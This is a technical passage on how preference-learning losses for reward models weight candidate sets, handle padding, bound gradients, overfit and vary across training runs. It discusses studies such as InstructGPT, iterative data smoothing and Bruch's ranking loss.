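The right weighting depends on where the errors come from. If a different annotator judges each pair, a set of nine candidates supplies 36 independent judgments, and every pair should have the same weight.

Under the Plackett-Luce model, a person who ranks nine responses makes eight independent choices, and a person who ranks four makes three. The Plackett-Luce loss gives each choice its own term, so it needs no adjustment for set size. For the pairwise loss, the best weights follow from the variance formulas used for the precision figures in the last section. If the responses are close in quality and the scores are a weighted sum of features, the developer should divide each set's summed loss by K + 1, where K is the number of responses in the set. A set of nine then counts three times as much as a set of four.

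The next table shows how many more prompts other weightings need to reach the same precision, with equal numbers of both sizes.

| Weighting of the pairwise loss | Weight of a set of nine relative to a set of four | Extra prompts needed |
|---|---|---|
| per decision | 2.7 | 0.3% |
| per pair | 6 | 6% |
| per prompt | 1 | 33% |

Equal weight per decision is nearly optimal here, and equal weight per prompt wastes a quarter of the data. But the calculation assumes that labels follow the Plackett-Luce model and that errors on different responses to a prompt have no common cause. If an annotator misreads a prompt, most of her ranking may be wrong, and having her rank five more responses only adds more wrong pairs. She may also value brevity on one prompt and detail on the next. As the variation between prompts grows relative to the noise within each ranking, the best weighting moves closer to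 equal weight per prompt.

Equal weight per prompt also makes sense because a small reward model may be unable to fit every kind of prompt well, so it has to fit some kinds better than others. If users will send all kinds of prompts equally often, one kind shouldn't influence that tradeoff more just because its candidate sets were larger.

For partial rankings, the number of decisions matters more than the number of candidates. An annotator who ranks only the top two of nine responses makes two choices, which determine the preference in 15 pairs. When the responses are close in quality, her label contains about 92% as much information as a full ranking of four, which determines only six pairs. A loss that sums over pairs gives the top-two label two and a half times as much weight as the full ranking.

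*Combinatorial Bandits with Relative Feedback* (2019) reaches a similar result for algorithms that repeatedly choose which options to show people. The lowest achievable regret from showing poor options doesn't depend on how many options the algorithm can show at once, but it falls as people rank more of their top choices.

### Padding is not a candidate

Computers process a batch fastest when all its candidate sets are the same size, so programs usually pad the smaller ones. For example, a program adds five empty responses to a set of four to fill nine slots. The loss must ignore these empty responses, which often have a score of 0.

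In the running example, A, B, C and D have scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, and the exponentials add up to 11.475. Five padded scores of 0 raise this total to 16.475. The probability that the model assigns to A falls from 0.644 to 0.448, and the top-choice loss rises from 0.440 to 0.802. The padding also acts as a set of responses that every real response should beat. Without padding, adding a constant to all the real scores doesn't change the loss, but with padding, raising them all reduces it. Prompts with small candidate sets, which have the most padding, will therefore tend to get higher scores even when their responses are no better.

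The standard solution is to set the padded scores to minus infinity before taking exponentials, so that they contribute nothing. A Plackett-Luce loss also has to skip choices that involve only padding, and a pairwise loss has to drop every pair that includes padding. An averaged loss must divide by the number of real pairs, because dividing the total loss from six real pairs by 36 would give the prompt a sixth of its intended weight.

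Counting padding as real responses is a hard mistake to notice in DPO. An empty response has a log-probability of zero under both the trained model and the reference model, so its score is 0, the same as every real response's score at the start of training. The first loss value provides a simple test. With top-choice cross-entropy, it should be log 4, or 1.39, for a set of four padded to nine. If it is log 9, or 2.20, the program is counting the padding.

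### When harder prompts get more candidates

Set size may depend on the prompt. A developer may collect more responses to difficult prompts, hoping that one will be good, or fewer, because the responses take longer to read.

Suppose half the prompts are easy, with an error rate of 5% per pair, and the other half are hard, with an error rate of 25%. Weighting prompts equally gives an overall error rate of 15%. Weighting pairs equally gives 22% if the hard prompts have nine candidates and the easy ones have four, and 8% if the sizes are swapped. The ε in robust DPO should therefore be the average error rate under the same weights as the loss, though even a correct average can be wrong for most pairs.

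One could also give unreliable prompts less weight. *Generalized Weak Supervision for Neural Information Retrieval* (2023) does this for search queries labelled by an imperfect ranking model. It estimates, without relevance labels, how well that model performs on each query and weights the query accordingly.

Tang and Feng (2025), in *Beyond Pairwise*, derive a similar weight for language models from a different theory of rankings, the Mallows model. It assumes that each prompt has a central ranking and that other rankings become less likely the further they are from it. A constant φ between 0 and 1 describes how much people disagree about the prompt. If the annotator picks only the best response, the loss is

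−log φ × Σ σ(s(j) − s(best)), with the sum over the other K − 1 candidates

The loss is a sum of K − 1 sigmoid losses, one per comparison. The factor −log φ is 2.30 for a prompt where people mostly agree (φ = 0.1) and 0.11 for one where they mostly don't (φ = 0.9), but it doesn't correct for the number of comparisons. At equal scores and the same φ, the total push from a set of nine candidates is 2.7 times that from a set of four, although the annotator made one choice in each case.

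Reducing the weight of difficult prompts can hurt training, because they may be the ones the model most needs to learn from and disagreement doesn't always mean error.

### How far can one prompt move the model?

The total push also has an upper limit, which limits the damage a badly labelled prompt can do in one training step. If the model assigns probability p to the labelled favourite, top-choice cross-entropy pushes the favourite up by 1 − p and the other responses down by 1 − p in total. The total push is therefore 2(1 − p), which is always below 2.

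A single pair is the same case with two candidates, so its limit is also 2. The average over pairs can't exceed this limit, while summing all K(K − 1)/2 pairs gives a limit of K(K − 1). The Plackett-Luce loss sums K − 1 choices, each with a limit of 2, so its total can't exceed 2(K − 1).

| Loss | Limit on total push | K = 4 | K = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| top-choice | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| pairwise, averaged | 2 | 2 | 2 |
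| Plackett-Luce | 2(K − 1) | 6 | 16 |
| pairwise, summed | K(K − 1) | 12 | 72 |

The Plackett-Luce loss comes close to its limit when the model is very confident and the annotator ranks the responses in the opposite order to the model. The loss then pushes the model's top-scored response down by almost K − 1 and each of the others up by almost 1. The summed pairwise loss never gets near its limit for K above 2, because of the cancellation described above. Its total push stays below 8 for a set of four and below 40 for a set of nine.

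These limits also bound the gradient for the model's parameters. To get that gradient, we multiply each response's push by how its score changes with the parameters, then add the results. The gradient's length is therefore at most the total push times the largest sensitivity of any one score, whether the scores come from a neural network or a simple formula.

### Do longer lists make generalization worse?

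*Generalization error bounds for learning to rank* (Tewari and Chaudhuri, 2015) used the same quantity to study how well linear ranking models, which score a document by a weighted sum of its features, perform on new queries. An earlier bound by Chapelle and Wu grew with √(m/n), where m is the number of documents in each list and n is the number of queries. Under that bound, lists 100 times as long could require 100 times as many queries for the same guarantee.

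Tewari and Chaudhuri showed that this growth isn't inevitable. If G is the limit on the total push, W the largest allowed length of the weight vector and R the largest length of a document's feature vector, one pass of gradient descent on a convex loss gives an expected loss on new queries of at most

best achievable loss + G W R √(2/n)

List length appears only through G. A more general result that also covers nonconvex losses has extra logarithmic factors, one of which contains the list length. Longer lists need not do harm because the model applies the same weights to every document, so a longer list adds no parameters. Reward models share this property, since one network scores every response.

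For ListNet, a cross-entropy method introduced in 2007, G is 2 for lists of any length. For RankSVM, an older method that sums a loss over pairs, G grows with the square of the list length. Tewari and Chaudhuri suggest that this difference may be one reason ListNet usually performs better.

G also depends on the scale of the loss, which weakens that explanation. If every list has the same length, dividing RankSVM's loss by the number of pairs removes the growth without changing which scores minimize the loss. Similarly, dividing the Plackett-Luce loss by K − 1 reduces its limit to 2. So when all sets are the same size, a large limit doesn't show that a loss generalizes badly. The limit is more informative when sizes vary, because the largest sets can then have far more influence than the others.

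### A test on search data

Bruch (2021) tested the idea experimentally in *An Alternative Cross Entropy Loss for Learning-to-Rank*. Each document in his data has a relevance grade from 0 to 4 rather than a rank. ListNet turns the grades y into target probabilities proportional to exp(y), turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax, and minimizes the cross-entropy between the two. Top-choice cross-entropy is the special case where one item has all the target probability.

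Bruch's loss differs from ListNet's only in its target, which is proportional to 2^y − γ, where y is the document's grade and γ is a number between 0 and 1. In his experiments, Bruch drew a new random γ for each document at every training step. For three documents with grades 4, 2 and 0, ListNet's targets are 87%, 12% and 2%, while Bruch's are 79%, 18% and 3% when γ is 0.5. His target resembles the formula for NDCG (normalized discounted cumulative gain), a standard measure of search quality. NDCG gives each document credit of 2^y − 1 and reduces that credit for documents further down the list. Bruch proves that minimizing his loss also raises a lower bound on a transformed version of NDCG.

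The main competitor was LambdaMART, which specifies gradients directly instead of deriving them from a known loss. Like LiPO, it weights each pair's cross-entropy gradient by how much swapping the two items would change the search-quality measure, here NDCG. Bruch proves that the total push is at most 2 for his loss and at most σm² for LambdaMART, where σ here is a constant that sets the gradient's steepness.

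The square exaggerates the difference because the proof replaces every change in NDCG with 1, and most changes are much smaller. Using their actual sizes gives a limit of 2σ(m − 1) log₂(m + 1), which grows only slightly faster than the length of the list. With 120 documents and σ = 1, this limit is about 1,650 instead of 14,400, which is still far above 2.

Bruch used all three methods to train large collections of decision trees on two datasets of about 30,000 queries each. Web30K averages 120 documents per query, and Yahoo averages 24. The table shows NDCG in percent for the top five and top ten results on clean labels, averaged over 100 random splits of the data.

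| Loss | Web30K, top 5 | Web30K, top 10 | Yahoo, top 5 | Yahoo, top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ListNet | 47.68 | 49.76 | 71.76 | 76.52 |
| Bruch's loss | 48.23 | 50.27 | 73.37 | 77.84 |

Bruch's loss did best and ListNet did worst, with LambdaMART in between (for example, 49.94 for the top ten on Web30K). Bruch's loss and ListNet have the same gradient limit of 2, so the limit can't explain why Bruch's loss beat ListNet, and a small limit does not make a model accurate.

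### What happened when Bruch added noise

Bruch then compared his loss with LambdaMART under three kinds of noise, always testing on the original labels. First, he added random documents from other queries to each list and labelled them irrelevant. LambdaMART's accuracy fell more, especially on Yahoo, where the lists are short. A random document rarely answers a different query, so most of the added labels were probably correct, and the experiment mainly tested the effect of list length.

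Second, he replaced a share of the grades with random ones, half of which were 0. LambdaMART again got worse faster, this time more clearly on Web30K.

The third test used simulated clicks. An artificial user read a shuffled list from the top and clicked on each document with a probability that depended on its grade, from 5% for grade 0 to 95% for grade 4. The list ended at the first click, so each list had one clicked document and the lists varied in length. Bruch then raised the probability of clicking on an irrelevant document in steps of five percentage points. His loss did better at every noise level, and its accuracy fell more slowly.

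These results fit the idea that a smaller limit on the gradient makes a loss more resistant to noise, but they don't isolate that effect, because the two methods also use different targets and one method's targets include random variation. ListNet would have been the obvious comparison because it has the same limit as Bruch's loss, but Bruch left it out of the noise tests. He also acknowledges that such limits are only a loose measure of a model's complexity.

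### What carries over to language models

The formulas for the total push apply to any model that scores responses, but the size of Bruch's effect probably doesn't carry over. His lists averaged 24 or 120 documents, and at those lengths the limits differ by a factor of hundreds. With four responses, the limit for Plackett-Luce is only three times that for top-choice cross-entropy.

Language model developers often cap the length of each batch's gradient, which stops one prompt from moving the model very far. The cap doesn't rebalance the prompts within a batch, so a set of nine candidates can still outweigh the smaller sets. Common optimizers also rescale gradients by their recent size, so multiplying the whole loss by a constant makes little difference, but changing the relative weights of prompts still affects training.

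Human rankings also lack the grades that ListNet and Bruch's loss need. A developer could give the responses A, B, C and D grades of 3, 2, 1 and 0, but ListNet's loss would then be lowest when the scores of neighbouring responses differ by exactly one point, so the model would learn the same gap between two nearly identical responses as between a good response and a false one. NDCG is also a poor guide for a reward model because it gives most credit to the top places, whereas reinforcement learning needs useful scores for mediocre responses too.

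### Recent tests with different set sizes

When Tang and Feng increased the candidate set for language models from two to three and then five, results generally improved, but with five candidates, ranking only the top two worked best. This fits the earlier suspicion that the lower ranks are noisier. Wu and colleagues found no consistent gain from K = 4 over K = 2 without their robust term.

*Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs, 2026) directly compared candidate set sizes and losses on simulated robot tasks. A vision-language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, ranked images by how close the robot was to finishing its task. A reward model learned from these rankings, and the robot learned from the reward model. Every method got four labels per round for 182 rounds. The table shows the trained robot's success rate in percent, averaged over five seeds.

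| Loss and set size | Open a drawer | Close a door | Press a button |
|---|---|---|---|
| single pair, K = 2 | 89 | 39 | 38 |
| all pairs, K = 3 | 83 | 44 | 36 |
| all pairs, K = 4 | 84 | 52 | 45 |
| all pairs, K = 5 | 89 | 47 | 7 |
| Plackett-Luce, K = 3 | 74 | 40 | 22 |
| Plackett-Luce, K = 4 | 86 | 48 | 41 |
| Plackett-Luce, K = 5 | 81 | 54 | 26 |

No set size or loss was best on all three tasks. With K = 5, the reward model trained on up to 7,280 pairs, ten times as many as with single pairs, but the success rate was the same on the drawer task and much lower on the button task. The standard errors range from 3 to 22 points, so most of these differences could be due to chance. On the button task at K = 5, Plackett-Luce succeeded 26% of the time and the all-pairs loss 7%, but correcting for the number of comparisons raised the p-value from 0.045 to 0.405.

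Katkuri and colleagues emphasize that at least one Plackett-Luce set size was competitive on every task. But this compares three Plackett-Luce results per task with one for single pairs, and single pairs still did better on the drawer task than any of the three. Each run also used only one set size, so the experiment can't show how to weight a dataset that mixes sets of four and nine.

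## Which losses overfit, and what makes training runs vary?

A model overfits when it fits the particular labels in its training set at the expense of predicting new ones. Training variance is how much results differ when someone repeats training with another random seed, data order or sample of labels. Either can occur without the other. Ten runs on the same data may all memorize the same wrong label, in which case their agreement would hide the overfitting. Even without overfitting, runs can disagree about near-ties because the data contain little information about them.

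### Why cross-entropy keeps raising margins

Statisticians call preference data separable when some set of scores orders every training pair as its label does. Doubling those scores doubles every margin and lowers the cross-entropy on every pair, so the loss has no minimum and training can keep lowering it indefinitely. A large network can often match every label, because most pairs have only one label and therefore no conflicting label on the same pair.

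The growth slows because the weight of a pair shrinks roughly as exp(−m). The next table follows a single pair with one label, which may be wrong. It assumes the margin starts at zero and moves only under its own gradient, at a speed equal to the weight.

| Loss | Margin at time 10 | Time 100 | Time 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| pairwise cross-entropy | 2.2 | 4.6 | 6.9 |
| sigmoid | 1.9 | 4.5 | 6.9 |
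| robust DPO, ε = 0.2 | 4.5 | 35 | 335 |
| label smoothing, ε = 0.1 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| ramp | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

A model trained with the sigmoid loss memorizes an isolated label almost as thoroughly as one trained with cross-entropy. The sigmoid loss reduces the effect of a wrong label only where other pairs have already pushed the margin in the opposite direction. Robust DPO fits the isolated label fastest and also adds variance to the gradient.

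Margins that are too large raise the test loss even if the ranking is right. If the true margin is 1, annotators prefer the better response 73% of the time. A model with a margin of 1 then has an average loss of 0.58 on new labels. A model with a margin of 4 has a loss of 1.09, which is worse than the 0.69 it would get by giving each response a 50% chance. Both models have the same accuracy because they predict the same winner. A rising test loss can therefore come from overconfidence and doesn't prove that the ranking has got worse. Overconfidence still matters in reinforcement learning, where the size of the reward differences affects the result.

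### A loss with a finite target

IPO (identity preference optimization), which Mohammad Azar and colleagues proposed in 2023, gives each margin a target and penalizes the squared distance from it. Let h be the difference between the two responses' log-probability ratios, before DPO multiplies it by β. The loss is

(h − 1/(2β))²

Since the margin is m = βh, this equals (m − ½)² / β², so the target margin is ½ whatever the value of β. With β = 0.1, the target for h is 5. In the DPO example at the start, training had moved h to 10 and the margin to 1. IPO would pull the margin back down toward ½.

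When every label on a pair agrees, the DPO loss keeps falling as the margin grows toward infinity, whatever β is. Azar and colleagues were concerned that β then no longer limits how far the language model drifts from the reference model. Under IPO, a larger β still allows less drift.

If a share q of the labels on a pair favours one response, the IPO loss is lowest at a margin of q − ½. Reversing a fraction ε of the labels at random multiplies q − ½ by 1 − 2ε, so at ε = 0.2 every target margin shrinks to 60% of its size. When scores are weighted sums of fixed features, the fitted scores all shrink by that same factor, so their order is the same as with correct labels. Cross-entropy instead shrinks large gaps more than small ones, which is why it produced a wrong order in the example with unevenly compared responses.

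But IPO gets that example wrong even with perfect labels. The true scores of A, B, C and D were 5, 4, 2 and 0, and annotators compared A with D, B with C, and C with D. IPO puts A 0.49 above D, B 0.38 above C and C 0.38 above D, so B ends up above A. Cross-entropy recovers the right order from the same labels. IPO therefore protects against runaway margins and uneven shrinkage, but it introduces a distortion even when the labels have no errors.

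In experiments by Cao and colleagues, plain IPO beat plain DPO on both models. This fits the idea that finite targets help, but each result came from a single training run.

### One unlucky comparison

In *Iterative Data Smoothing*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024) attribute cross-entropy's overfitting to responses that annotators rarely compare. In their example, response A has a true reward of 1, and B and C have rewards of 0. The dataset compares A with B 1,000 times and A with C once. The 1,000 comparisons are enough to estimate the margin between A and B accurately. The single comparison of A with C has a 27% chance of favouring C. If it does, minimizing cross-entropy puts C's reward infinitely far above A's, and a language model trained to maximize this reward would always choose C.

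Their lower bound generalizes the example. For any dataset size n above 500, they construct a problem with three responses where the fitted model's expected loss has a probability of at least 0.09 of exceeding the best possible loss by an arbitrarily large amount. The dataset compares A with C once on average, and the chance of exactly one such comparison is about 37%. The 0.09 comes from taking 27% of that 37%, which is about 10%.

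The bound requires training to run until the margin is infinite. The comparison of A with C makes up only 1/n of the expected loss, so with n = 1,000 and a learned margin of 10 in the wrong direction, the excess loss is about 0.007. Harm to the language model is much more realistic, because choosing C loses a full point of reward however small the wrong margin is.

The same example shows why developers often train reward models for only one pass. Zhu and colleagues show that after a single gradient step from equal scores, each response's score is proportional to its wins minus its losses, so a response with few comparisons can't get a high score this early. A has about 731 wins and 270 losses, while C has one win, so A is far ahead.

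### How iterative data smoothing works

Stopping early leaves the well-measured gaps too small as well. Iterative data smoothing tries to keep training on them while ignoring the rare comparisons. After each pass, it moves every label part of the way towards the model's current prediction:

new label = (1 − b) × old label + b × σ(m)

The next pass trains on these soft labels with ordinary cross-entropy. In the experiments on language models, b was 0.7. If a label favours A with certainty and the model gives A a probability of 0.73, the label becomes 0.81 after one pass.

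On any one pair, the model moves towards the label while the label moves towards the model, and they meet in between. Let a be the speed at which the margin moves, which is proportional to the number of labels on the pair, and let μ be the share of labels favouring A. For small steps starting from a margin of zero, the two meet where

σ(m) = μ − (b/a) m

Cross-entropy would settle at the same point if the loss included a penalty of (b/2a) m². With b/a = 2 for a single label, the margin stops at 0.22 instead of growing without limit. For a pair with 1,000 labels, b/a is 0.002, so a true margin of 1 comes out as 0.99. In the example with one wrong label, A finishes about 0.28 ahead of C because comparisons with B also raised A's score. If b/a for the single label were below about 0.75, C would still finish first.

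Zhu and colleagues' own theorem has a different end point, in which every margin returns to zero. Their equations move the labels of the losing minority away from the model's prediction, but the printed algorithm moves all labels towards it.

With b = 0.7, each pass shrinks the difference between a label and the model's prediction to 30% of what it was. If the predictions barely changed, the updates from endless training would add up to 1 + 0.3 + 0.09 + ..., or about 1.4 ordinary passes. The method is therefore much like stopping training early, and it weakens correct labels as well as wrong ones.

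The researchers tested reward models of 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on prompts and responses from Anthropic's helpful and harmless dataset. They treated the scores of a separate 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward and drew labels from them with the Bradley-Terry formula. Test loss began to rise after one or two passes with plain cross-entropy but kept falling with iterative smoothing. Language models trained against the smoothed reward kept improving in true reward, while those trained against the plain one got worse after a few thousand steps. For both methods, the researchers picked the reward model with the lowest validation loss, so the plain method already had the benefit of early stopping.

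An experiment on artificial data with 10 and 20 responses used a single random seed, although the researchers note that the results depend heavily on which observations were drawn. They also acknowledge that label bias, as well as chance, may contribute to overfitting. RE-PO, which came later, revises labels much as iterative smoothing does but never lets a label fall all the way to the model's prediction, so it continues to train on pairs that iterative smoothing would leave alone.

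### Why InstructGPT's reward model overfitted in one pass

A reward model can overfit even in a single pass over the training data if the same material appears many times within it. The labelers for InstructGPT ranked four to nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. The full version of *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that when all the pairs were shuffled into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in one pass, and attributes this to strong correlation between pairs from the same labeling task.

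They solved this by treating all the pairs from a prompt as one batch element and averaging the loss over them, so each prompt contributes to only one update. If a prompt has nine responses, each appears in eight pairs, so shuffling the pairs can make the model train on the same response in eight separate updates. The researchers note that repeating data within a pass causes overfitting, just as further passes do.

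Grouping also takes much less computation. The network scores each of the nine responses once, whereas treating the 36 pairs separately requires 72 scores. The conference version of *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* gives only this computational reason for grouping, while Lambert gives the statistical one.

A standard formula from survey statistics shows how much correlation matters. If n observations all have the same correlation ρ with one another, their average is as precise as the average of

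n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent observations. With 36 pairs and a correlation of 0.3, this is 36 / 11.5, or about 3. The six pairs from a ranking of four are worth 2.4, so ranking five more responses adds surprisingly little. However many pairs there are, the total can't exceed 1/0.3, or 3.3.

The correlation of 0.3 is an illustration, and nobody measured it for InstructGPT. Some correlation is unavoidable, because among equally good responses, learning that A beat B raises the chance that A also beat C from one half to two thirds, a correlation of one third. Pairs with no response in common are independent under the Plackett-Luce model, but they become correlated if the labeler misread the prompt. A uniform correlation fits this misreading better than it fits ordinary ranking noise.

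Grouping doesn't make the gradient less noisy for a given number of pairs. In a batch of 72 shuffled pairs, nearly every pair comes from a different prompt, so the batch contains about 72 independent judgments. A batch of two complete rankings of nine also has 72 pairs, but at a correlation of 0.3 it is equivalent to only about six independent judgments. The benefit must come from using each response less often. With grouping, the model also takes fewer steps per prompt, so some of the improvement may come from training less.

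### Four sources of variation

Repeating an experiment can change the pairs that annotators see, the labels they give, the order of the data, or the model's random starting values. To measure the effect of one of these, a researcher has to keep the others fixed. Most repeated runs reuse one labelled dataset, so they don't measure how much results vary with the choice of pairs or the labels.

This omission is serious when preferences are noisy. If annotators favour A over B 73% of the time and only one of them labels the pair, the label will favour B in 27% of possible datasets. Retraining with new seeds on the collected dataset does not reveal this variation. Researchers can estimate it by resampling whole prompts, which keeps correlated pairs together, or by collecting new labels for the same pairs.

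Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, repeated their training with four seeds for each of three model sizes, from 1 to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained each reward model with pairwise cross-entropy for one pass through 92,858 pairs of summaries. Each started from a fine-tuned language model with a new, randomly initialized layer to output the score. They removed one source of randomness by switching off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training. All their reward models used the same loss, so we can't tell from these runs whether results would vary less with another loss.

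Four runs are also too few to measure variance precisely. If results follow a normal distribution, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation is 0.57 to 3.7 times the estimate. With ten runs, it is still 0.69 to 1.8 times the estimate. Showing that one loss has half the training variance of another would therefore require far more runs than preference researchers usually report.

### Ten reward models trained on the same labels

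In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on Anthropic's helpful and harmless dataset, changing only the order of the data. They calculated the mean and standard deviation of the ten margins for each pair. The mean was negative for about 25% of the training pairs, so on average the models still ranked those responses against the labels they had trained on.

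Three of their examples indicate how much data order matters.

| Pair | Mean margin | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| study advice, label probably wrong | −5.86 | 0.75 |
| two similar questions about running | 0.003 | 0.22 |
| refusing to reveal a singer's address | 9.16 | 0.99 |

Another shuffle would almost never reverse the first or third ranking, but it could easily reverse the second. When the researchers sorted all the pairs by mean margin, the standard deviation was also larger at both extremes. They suggest that models do not score strong preferences and serious errors consistently. A simpler explanation is that runs differ in the overall scale of their scores. If the scale varied by 10% from run to run, this alone would give standard deviations of about 0.6 for the first pair and 0.9 for the third. Such variation would not be surprising, because cross-entropy does not determine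 the scale when data are separable.

The mean margin also helped identify questionable labels. On validation data, GPT-4 agreed with the original label for 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest mean margins, 54.4% of those near zero and 16.4% of the 500 with the lowest. Some of this difference could come from biases GPT-4 shares with the reward models, but the difference is large.

Wang and colleagues then split the training data into tenths by mean margin and trained a new reward model on each. The models trained on the two lowest tenths did worse than guessing on validation pairs, and the next two did about as well as guessing. Reversing the labels in the lowest two tenths greatly improved accuracy. Some of this is expected, because the lowest tenths contain the labels that contradict the ten models' scores, so a new model trained on them will tend to learn the opposite of what the ten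 models learned. The experiment is good evidence that the ten models had learned something that generalizes, but weaker evidence that each of the contradicting labels was an error.

The tenth with the highest margins didn't produce the best model either. Its training loss quickly fell to near zero while the validation loss rose, as one would expect from separable data. Label smoothing prevented this. An "adaptive margin" helped only slightly on these pairs by itself but worked well with smoothing. This method subtracts the ten models' mean margin, μ̂, from the new model's margin inside the loss:

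loss = −log σ(m − μ̂)

The printed formula has a misplaced bracket that would prevent μ̂ from affecting training. With the bracket corrected, a pair whose margin already equals μ̂ still has a weight of 0.5, so the adaptive margin alone does not stop margins from growing. Adding smoothing of 0.1 gives each margin a finite target, 2.2 above μ̂, so strong preferences get larger targets than weak ones. This could explain why the adaptive margin and smoothing worked better together.

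On the full dataset, plain cross-entropy and the adaptive margin alone did best on the original validation labels. Their accuracy on those labels peaked at about 4,500 steps and then declined, while their accuracy on GPT-4's labels fluctuated. Three methods that also reversed or smoothed the suspect labels were steadier. In reinforcement learning without a penalty for drifting from the starting model, language models trained on rewards from these three methods drifted steadily, while those trained on rewards from the other two drifted rapidly and erratically late in training. GPT-4-turbo judged the resulting models to be clearly better on harmful prompts, with smaller gains on 100 ordinary ones.

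Training ten models just to clean the data takes a lot of compute. RE-PO and FA-DPO later used a single run to estimate which labels were doubtful, and their gains on ordinary, uncorrupted labels were modest. Neither has evidence as direct as agreement among ten models, but those models aren't fully independent because they are trained on the same labels. If most annotators favour long responses, all ten models will learn to favour them too.

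### Do lists make gradients less noisy?

Supporters of listwise losses often claim that these losses reduce variance. In *Listwise Direct Preference Optimization with Multi-Dimensional Preference Mixing*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that a DPO update can vary greatly because it depends on one sampled pair, whereas a target covering all the candidates gives a "lower-variance" signal. Their method, λ-DPO, extends top-choice cross-entropy by spreading the target probability over all the candidates. It mixes the targets for four qualities, including helpfulness and honesty, with adjustable weights.

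The argument is sound if the alternative is one pair per prompt, but a developer with a full ranking can also use all its pairs. The table compares the variance of the gradient under the Plackett-Luce model when all responses are equally good and have equal scores. It scales each loss to respond equally strongly to a real difference in quality, because otherwise multiplying a loss by a small number would reduce the variance.

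| What the loss uses from each ranking | Relative variance, K = 4 | Relative variance, K = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| one random pair | 3.8 | 12.3 |
| all pairs | 1.06 | 1.14 |
| Plackett-Luce | 1 | 1 |

Almost all of the reduction comes from using more of the ranking, not from the listwise formula. Soft targets remove another source of noise, in pairwise losses as well as listwise ones, because a target of 73% doesn't jump between 0 and 1 as individual votes do. If the target is inaccurate, its error remains.

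Sun and colleagues report accuracy on six benchmarks but not how much gradients or repeated runs varied. Across four language models, λ-DPO's average accuracy was 1.0 to 4.8 points higher than DPO's. On WSC273, a set of 273 questions about what pronouns refer to, three of the four gains over DPO amount to only nine or ten questions. λ-DPO also used ratings of several qualities in training, so the extra information in them could explain its advantage.

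Measuring gradient noise properly would require holding a model fixed, drawing many batches of the same prompts, and comparing how much the scaled gradients vary under each loss. Even a large reduction in this noise wouldn't settle how much training runs vary. Less noisy gradients should make results depend less on the order of the data, but every run would still learn from the same sample of labels.

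### When differences work better than ratings

When a dataset contains numerical ratings, a developer can train on the ratings themselves or on the differences between them. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, September 2026) is a theoretical paper about when training on the differences is better. This team is different from the one behind SSPO.

Their model splits the true reward into two parts:

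reward = f(prompt, response) + b(prompt)

The second part, b, is the same for every response to a prompt. For example, people may give lower ratings to all answers about a depressing subject. Direct regression minimizes the squared error of each predicted rating, so b can distort it if the model cannot represent b. Difference regression minimizes the squared error of each predicted gap between two ratings for the same prompt, so b cancels. This is IPO's squared loss with the rating gap as the target instead of a constant. Summed over all pairs, it is equivalent to direct regression with each prompt's average error subtracted before squaring.

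For linear models, the main terms in the error bounds are

direct regression: e + vd/N

difference regression: vd′/N

N is the total number of ratings, v is the variance of the rating noise, d is the number of features, and d′ is the number of independent ways features vary between responses to the same prompt. The error that b causes even in the best possible direct model is e, and more data can't remove it. Direct regression has further terms that depend on b and shrink as the number of prompts grows.

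d′ is never larger than d, which favours differences, but both bounds also contain a term that depends on how evenly the data cover the features, and this term can favour either method. Comparing two responses reveals nothing about the value of a feature they share. If nearly all the responses to each prompt are equally polite, few pairs contain information about the value of politeness, whereas direct regression can also learn from differences between prompts.

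A simulation with 200 prompts and eight responses per prompt shows the tradeoff. On each prompt, one of two response types was rare. When the rare type had a probability of 2%, only about 30 of the 200 prompts would contain both types. Direct regression led to better choices when b was zero, and difference regression led to better choices once b was large enough.

Lee and colleagues also tested both methods on 1,000 real prompts, using three existing reward models to supply the ratings. They trained simple linear scorers on 800 prompts and measured how much reward the scorers' choices lost on the other 200. Over five seeds, difference regression was significantly better with all three reward models when each prompt had at least 64 rated responses. At 512 responses, it reduced the lost reward by 9.7%, 13.0% and 24.0%. Few human datasets have close to 64 rated responses per prompt, so these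 results apply mainly to ratings from models.

The theory covers only squared losses, and the researchers leave pairwise cross-entropy to future work. It explains why pairwise training can help even without labelling errors. It also fits the finding that annotators differ in their average ratings. If one annotator rates all the responses to a prompt, their leniency is part of b and cancels, but if different annotators rate them, the differences in leniency remain.

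### More data when a third of the labels point the other way

In another study from September 2026, *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias tested how well reward models improve with more data when labels are noisy. They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the ground truth and trained smaller ones, of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, for one pass over up to 300,000 pairs with pairwise cross-entropy. No response appeared in more than one pair, which avoids the repetition that made InstructGPT's reward model overfit.

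They then used each small reward model to pick the best of up to 8,192 responses to a prompt. As the number of candidates grows, the true reward first rises and can eventually fall, because the small model's mistakes increasingly determine which response it picks. The highest true reward they recorded grew roughly with √log M, where M is the number of training pairs. Going from 600 pairs to 300,000 raises √log M by only 40%.

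For the noisy version, they drew each label from the Bradley-Terry formula, and 33.6% of the labels favoured the response with the lower true reward. The same curve still fitted well, explaining 94.7% to 96.3% of the variation in the results, compared with 97.0% to 99.2% for noiseless labels. The noise may still have done considerable harm, because a curve can keep its shape while all its values fall. The data also don't clearly favour √log M over log M, which fitted slightly better with noisy labels and the smallest model.

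Every prompt contributed 300 pairs, so M increases with the number of prompts, from two in the smallest dataset to 1,000 in the largest. The study therefore can't separate the benefit of more comparisons from the benefit of more varied prompts. The researchers drew the noisy labels once and kept the same starting model and data order as in the noiseless version. This isolates the effect of that one draw, but doesn't show how much another draw would have changed the results.

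The 33.6% is the average rate of honest disagreement that the Bradley-Terry model would predict if every pair had a true margin of 0.68, not an error rate in the sense of ε. Plain cross-entropy can recover the true margins from such labels with enough data, so setting ε to 0.336 in robust DPO would add bias rather than remove it.

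## How can two losses be compared fairly when the test labels are noisy too?

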